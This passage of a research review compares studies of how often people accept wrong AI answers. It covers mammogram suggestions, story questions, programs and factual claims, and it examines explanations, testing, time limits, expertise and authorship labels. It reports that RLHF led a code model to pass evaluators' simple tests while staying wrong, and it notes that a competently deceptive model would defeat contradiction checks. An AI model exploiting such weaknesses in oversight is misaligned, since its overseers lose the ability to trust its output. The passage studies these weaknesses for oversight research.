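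This does not necessarily mean that clinicians check the drafts carefully, because they can edit a draft without correcting its errors. Researchers commonly measured how much clinicians changed a draft and how long the message was. A clinician who rewrote the greeting and left a wrong dose in place would count as having edited the draft. The review also found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, which leaves more claims to check in each message.

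The clearest experiment on experts who receive wrong AI advice used images, not text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. With each one, they saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

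| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists accepted at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones at most about 55%. The actual rates were probably lower, because radiologists could also choose a different wrong category, and they misjudged about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was right.

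Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have missed how much experience mattered.

These rates may not apply to daily practice. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, and they might check a rarely wrong product even less closely than they checked the simulated one. The simulated suggestions were also only categories, with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text from a language model could make doctors even more likely to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues did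 miss more errors in assertive texts, but they were not experts in the subjects.

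## Which task features go with high false acceptance

Experience strongly affected how many wrong suggestions the radiologists accepted. The studies of text and code differ in other ways that could matter as much: how much work checking takes, whether evaluators have the source text or can run a test, how hard the questions are, how long evaluators have, and whether a fluent explanation comes with the answer. Comparing studies can suggest which of these features matter, but only an experiment that changes one feature and keeps the others fixed can show it.

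### The rates side by side

The table below includes a rate from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave 192 people from Prolific four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had already answered every question, and each person got exactly one that it had answered wrong. People gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. In 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had been wrong, people ended up with the right answer, so they accepted its wrong answer in at most 120, or 62.5%.

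| Task and study | Model and year of study | Evaluators | Time per answer | What they could check against | False acceptance rate | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 2024 | 35 screened freelancers | 3-minute limit | Whole passage | Before RLHF: 41.0% and 46.7%. After: 65.1%† and 70.2%† | 40% to 50% |
| Competition programs, Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, 2024 | 10 screened students | 10-minute limit | Tests they wrote and ran | Before RLHF: 29.6%. After: 47.9%† | 40% to 50% |
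| Assertions about code, Kaufman and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2026 | 86 Python programmers | About 2 minutes taken | Description of the function | 51% | 50% |
| Programming questions, Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | 12 people, mostly students | About 4 minutes | Web search, running code | 39% | 40% |
| Factual claims, Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | 16 people per group | No limit | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs, for one group | 65% without paragraphs, 57% with them | 50% |
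| Law, medicine and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2025 | 192 members of the public | About 7 minutes taken | Their own questions to the model | At most 62.5%† | 50% |
| Story questions, Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Mostly student debaters | No limit, but extra rounds cost points | Verified quotations, own questions | 13%† | 50% |
| Story questions, Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | 21 screened judges | Three rounds | Verified quotations | 33% to 44%† | 50% |
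| School maths, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues | Planted errors, laid out by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 125 people in four groups | About 65 seconds taken | The problem | 18% to 29%† for plain text | 50% |
| School maths, Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4 family, 2024 | 75 contractors | 45-second limit | The problem, without paper or calculator | Can't be computed† | 50% |
| Medical answers, Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3, 2024 | 96 members of the public | Texts of about 40 words | Nothing | 87%† | 50% |
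| Five kinds of short answer, Zhou and colleagues | GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, 2024 | Members of the public | No limit given | The question | 10% to 40%† | 25% |
| Software fixes, METR | Up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | Maintainers of the software | No ten-minute limit | Software they knew well | 4%† | 50% |
| Summaries, Saunders and colleagues | Flaws planted by people, 2022 | Paid readers | No limit | Whole source text | 73% of flaws missed† | None |

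A dagger marks a figure that can't be compared directly with the others, for these reasons:

- The rates after RLHF come from training that the critique in ICLR Blogposts considers faulty.
- GPT-3.5 sometimes changed its mind and argued for the right answer while people were questioning it.
- Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues told the model which answer to defend, so its arguments may differ from the ones it would give for its own mistakes.
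- Both school maths studies report accuracy. In one of them, the accuracy fixes the rate only within a range. In the other, it sets only an upper limit.
- Some of the "low accuracy" medical answers were ones that no doctor had called wrong.
- The 10% to 40% range comes from press reports that disagree about what it measures.
- METR's rate comes from a single fix.
- Saunders and colleagues counted flaws that readers missed, not summaries that they approved.

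The rates without a dagger run from 29.6% for programs to 65% for factual claims. Among these tasks, people did clearly better than chance only when judging programs, and clearly worse only when judging factual claims. They did about as well as guessing on assertions, programming questions and story questions.

### Stories and programs before RLHF

The cleanest comparison between two tasks comes from the study by Wen and colleagues, which used the same confidence scale and definition of approval for story questions and programs. Before RLHF, the false acceptance rate was 29.6% for programs. For story questions, it was 41.0% with one reward model's set of questions and 46.7% with the other's, which is 11.4 and 17.1 points higher. The margin of error on each gap is about 13 points, so the smaller gap could be zero and the larger one could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

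After RLHF, the gaps were 17.2 and 22.3 points. The two rises differ by about 6 points, which is well within the margin of error, so this doesn't show that RLHF did more harm on stories.

Even if the gap is real, the kind of task may not be the cause, because the researchers also changed several other things between the two halves:

- Freelance readers judged the stories, and students judged the programs. The screening removed a larger share of the students.
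- Readers had three minutes and could not finish the passage, while programmers had ten minutes.
- A wrong verdict could cost a programmer $8 in pay, but it cost a reader only $1.50.
- The wrong story answers were options known to tempt readers, while the wrong programs included some that crashed.
- The story answers came with an argument written to persuade. The programs came without one.

The last two differences alone could explain the whole gap. If the programs had come with a confident explanation of why they worked, evaluators might have accepted them as often as the story answers. Any ranking of the studies in the table has the same problem, because the tasks, people, models and time limits all differ between studies.

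### An explanation attached to the answer

Of the task features linked to high false acceptance, the presence of an explanation has the best experimental support. In the study by Si and colleagues, reading an explanation raised agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from 51% to 65%.

Part of this effect comes from a lower threshold for acceptance. People who read only the explanation were slightly worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than people who read only the Wikipedia paragraphs (discrimination, d′, was about 0.7 versus 0.9). They were also much more willing to accept a verdict, whether it was right or wrong (leniency, c, was about −0.8 versus −0.35).

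In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations across three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Uncertain wording strongly lowered people's confidence, regardless of question type or which model wrote the explanation. Longer explanations raised confidence without improving people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

It makes sense to trust an answer less when its explanation sounds unsure, provided the model sounds unsure more often when it is wrong. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so explanations that expressed it accurately could reduce false acceptance. The length of an explanation is a poor sign of whether the answer is right, because a model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

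For both results, participants estimated the probability that an answer was correct and did not approve or reject it, so neither result is a false acceptance rate. But if people approve answers above some fixed level of confidence, anything that raises their confidence in every answer will also raise the share of wrong answers they approve.

Not every experiment found this effect. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts, but Kaufman and colleagues found that plain-English comments did not significantly change how accurately programmers judged assertions. A comment that restates a line of code gives no new reason to believe it, while ChatGPT's explanations gave reasons, some of them invented. This may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

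### Arguments for both answers

If a one-sided explanation makes people lenient, an explanation of the other side should make them stricter. Recchia and colleagues tested this by having half of their participants read GPT-3.5's argument for each of the two options before questioning the model.

People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift in log odds (the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

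The arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). The size of this gain appears only in a chart, but we can estimate it from overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. If the whole difference came from the quarter of questions that the model had got wrong, the gain on those questions was about 16 percentage points (4/0.25).

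The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result is weaker evidence than a test of one of their stated hypotheses. The planned tests showed no significant gain in overall accuracy. They also showed no sign that the arguments reduced the shift towards wrong answers more than the shift towards right ones, as we would expect if the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

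Si and colleagues' experiment supports the same reading, because arguments for both sides reduced agreement with ChatGPT's correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues found no such drop when the model was right, perhaps because their participants could question the model afterwards. In both studies, seeing the opposing argument mostly kept people from following the model.

Participants who read both arguments were also worse calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched the truth less well. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group confidently deferred to a model that was right 75% of the time, which produces good calibration without any checking. The same confidence would have been badly misplaced if the model had been right half the time.

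People who could question GPT-3.5 caught only about 21% of its 192 wrong answers by doing so. They answered correctly in 72 of those cases, and the researchers attribute 40 of the 72 to questioning that exposed contradictions or produced useful information. In another 20, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer instead of its original one. The remaining 12 include cases where people learned nothing useful, misreported their choice or already knew the answer.

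Contradictions were one of the main clues that an answer was wrong, as in the study by Si and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

### Difficulty and verification cost

Answers to harder questions should be harder to check, and they were for the pairs of programs that McAleese and colleagues showed to contractors and for the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues tested.

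But difficult tasks don't always have high false acceptance. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, evaluators reliably caught wrong answers even to anagrams that many people couldn't solve, but they didn't do so for science questions at any difficulty level. The study used the same questionnaire, recruitment and models for every task, so it is better evidence than a comparison between separate studies. It suggests that the effort of checking an answer matters more than the difficulty of finding one.

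In a second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Recchia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the probabilities that people gave to the right answers. In the model, these varied more between questions (standard deviation 0.85 in log odds) than between people (0.29).

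An average participant ended up giving the right answer a probability of roughly 77%. This would fall to about 59% on a question one standard deviation harder than average, but only to about 71% for a person one standard deviation worse than average. Part of the difference between questions comes from whether GPT-4 had answered them correctly, so the figures overstate how much difficulty alone matters.

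Two experiments changed how much effort it took to check an answer while keeping the task the same. In the study by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, the implied false acceptance rate was 18% to 29% for plain text and 5% to 16% for diagrams. These ranges don't overlap, so the diagrams probably reduced false acceptance.

Contractors also judged solutions more accurately after Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write ones that were easier to check, but the accuracy figures don't separate false acceptance from other errors.

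Both experiments used school maths, where a reader who sees the right step can confirm it in a few seconds. Quick checks don't help if people don't think of making them. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, only 10% of programmers rejected the faulty assertion about two lists, although they could have found the error in under a minute by trying a list with a repeated element.

Carrying out a check is therefore a separate difficulty from working out which check to make. For an anagram, both are easy, because everyone knows to compare the letters. For the assertion, the check was easy to carry out, but few people thought of it. For a long story, both are hard, because the evidence would be a sentence somewhere in 5,000 tokens and the evaluator doesn't know what it looks like.

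*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rely more on surface features as tasks get denser, but its design can't show that density is the cause. People rated answers from several language models in three rounds, and well-written wrong answers increasingly passed as credible. Each round changed both the tasks and the rating method, which ranged from detailed scales to simple checklists, so the increase could be due to denser tasks, the new rating method or fatigue.

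### Having the source text or the web

People can accept wrong answers even when they have the evidence in front of them. In the study by Si and colleagues, adding Wikipedia paragraphs to ChatGPT's explanation lowered agreement with its wrong verdicts by only 8 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points on that difference. Agreement was lower still among people who had only the paragraphs, so the explanation may have led people to read less.

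Comparisons between studies show the same pattern. Before RLHF, readers who had the whole story and three minutes did no better than student judges who saw only quotations and questioned human advisers. Readers in the study by Saunders and colleagues had the whole source text and no time limit, but still missed most of the planted flaws.

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who searched the web after reading GPT-4's answer became more confident in it, even when it was wrong and even though searching let them look for evidence that the model did not choose. The researchers suggest that people took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. For example, if a model correctly says that a Lojban phrase means "at the funeral" but then picks the wrong translation, looking up the phrase makes the answer seem better supported.

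Participants got 74% of the questions right, and agreeing with every GPT-4 answer would have got them 75%. The false acceptance rate implied by these scores depends on how many of the right answers participants accepted. If they accepted 90% of the right answers, they must have accepted about 74% of the wrong ones. If they accepted 80%, they must have accepted about 44% of the wrong ones.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The lists made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In the first wave, people with a list did slightly worse than people without one (72% against 74% correct). Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

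### Being able to run a test

Being able to test an answer may help people reject wrong ones, but it doesn't fully protect them. Programming was the only task in the table where evaluators could test answers directly, and before RLHF it had the lowest false acceptance rate of those without a dagger. After RLHF, its rate was 18.3 points higher, although evaluators could still run the programs.

The relative rise of 62% was about as large as for the story questions (59% and 50%), which evaluators couldn't test at all.

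Running tests gave so little protection because the model was trained with a reward that required a program to pass only two simple tests. It therefore learned to pass the kind of test that people write in ten minutes. A test helps catch errors only if the model hasn't already trained on similar ones.

The rate rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded only fully correct programs, although the evaluators had the same tools.

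Other studies of code also cast doubt on testing as a safeguard. Participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues could run code but did about as well as someone rating at random. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues could also run it but found fewer of the planted bugs than language models did.

None of these studies gave the same programs to one group that could run them and another that couldn't. The 29.6% false acceptance rate for programs may be low because evaluators could run tests, because the programs had obvious faults, or because the students, who had passed a screening, were good at spotting faults. After RLHF, evaluators still accepted a smaller share of wrong programs than of wrong story answers, so testing may help but not be enough to prevent false acceptance.

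### Time allowed

The longer tasks in the table had more false acceptance because they were harder to check. People spent about a minute on a school maths solution and accepted roughly 18% to 29% of the wrong ones. People who questioned GPT-3.5 spent about seven minutes and accepted up to 62.5%.

Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit directly, but only between 60 and 120 seconds. That range is too short to show when extra time starts to help with a long passage.

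People given extra time may also not use it. In the second wave of their web-research experiment, Recchia and colleagues told participants they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, and offered $15 for each correct answer on top of the basic $17.50. Few went over 20 minutes, and accuracy was 74% to 75%, about the same as in the first wave.

A fair test would set the time limit in proportion to the work, for example by giving different groups a quarter, half or all of the time a full check takes. The three minutes allowed for the story questions are about a fifth of the time a full check takes, and the 45 seconds allowed for a maths solution are a larger share.

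### Expertise

The radiologists provide the strongest evidence that expertise helps. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced were 26 points more accurate than the least experienced. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so the experienced group may also have differed in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without experience playing some part.

Studies of text and code have found much less effect of expertise. In the web-research experiment, Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect of medical, legal or constructed-language experience. Kaufman and colleagues found no significant effect of years of experience, and Kabir and colleagues found none for familiarity with the topic.

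This may be because "experience" meant something different in each study. A radiologist reads mammograms every day and can form an opinion without the AI. A lawyer who works on property sales has legal experience but may know no more than anyone else about a rule of evidence. The expertise that matters is probably the ability to answer the particular question yourself.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people with a model's help did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

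That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. As models learn more, this is true of fewer questions, and people who defer on the rest have no way to catch the model's errors.

Skilled checkers may also do better if they don't see the AI's answer before they start. Ten people did the web-research task without an AI answer and got 73% right on average, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers.

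GPT-4's answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones, moving both towards the model's own score of 75%. The unaided group had only ten people, so this evidence is weak. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, which they list as a limitation, so we can't tell from their study whether expert programmers would have been misled by the programs written after RLHF.

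### Who seems to have written the answer

People also judge the same text differently depending on its label. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should stay afraid of snakes because the tradition had saved lives. People had written all the comments with AI help, but each group of participants saw a different authorship label or none.

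| Label on the comments | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People who thought a human had led the writing rated sound comments only about half a point higher than faulty ones, compared with about 1.4 points higher for people who saw no label. The human-led label made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, and those who saw it finished the task about three minutes faster.

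The labels mattered even though the checks were easy and needed no outside knowledge. But the experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show how many people would have accepted a faulty comment as sound. Shekar and colleagues found a different pattern with medical answers, where the label "doctor" raised trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones. The two experiments don't show whose errors labels generally lead people to miss.

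An AI label doesn't seem to raise false acceptance by itself. Nahar and colleagues found higher ratings only when people believed a human had done most of the work. This could matter when an office sends out AI-written text under an employee's name.

### How many answers are wrong

The studies also differ in the share of wrong answers among those that people judged. Wen and colleagues chose most of their questions so that half of the answers were wrong, but other researchers used very different shares.

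| Study | Share of answers that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, plain text | 90% | 18% to 29% |
| Kabir and colleagues | About 63% | 39% |
| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | About 50% | 30% to 47% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 44% | 87% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 25% | At most 62.5% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation only | 22% | 65% |

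Except for the medical answers, people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when wrong answers were rarer. This is probably because people become more suspicious as they find more errors. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was correct most of the time, which would also make them less suspicious. The medical answers may be an exception because readers couldn't recognise the errors and so had no reason to become suspicious.

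This pattern comes entirely from comparing different studies, none of which varied the share of wrong answers while keeping everything else the same. The tasks with few errors also differ from the others in subject, format and evaluators. A direct test would mix the same 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones for one group and with 950 right ones for another. If the second group accepted more of the wrong answers, laboratory rates would understate false acceptance in everyday use, where people mostly see answers from models that are usually right.
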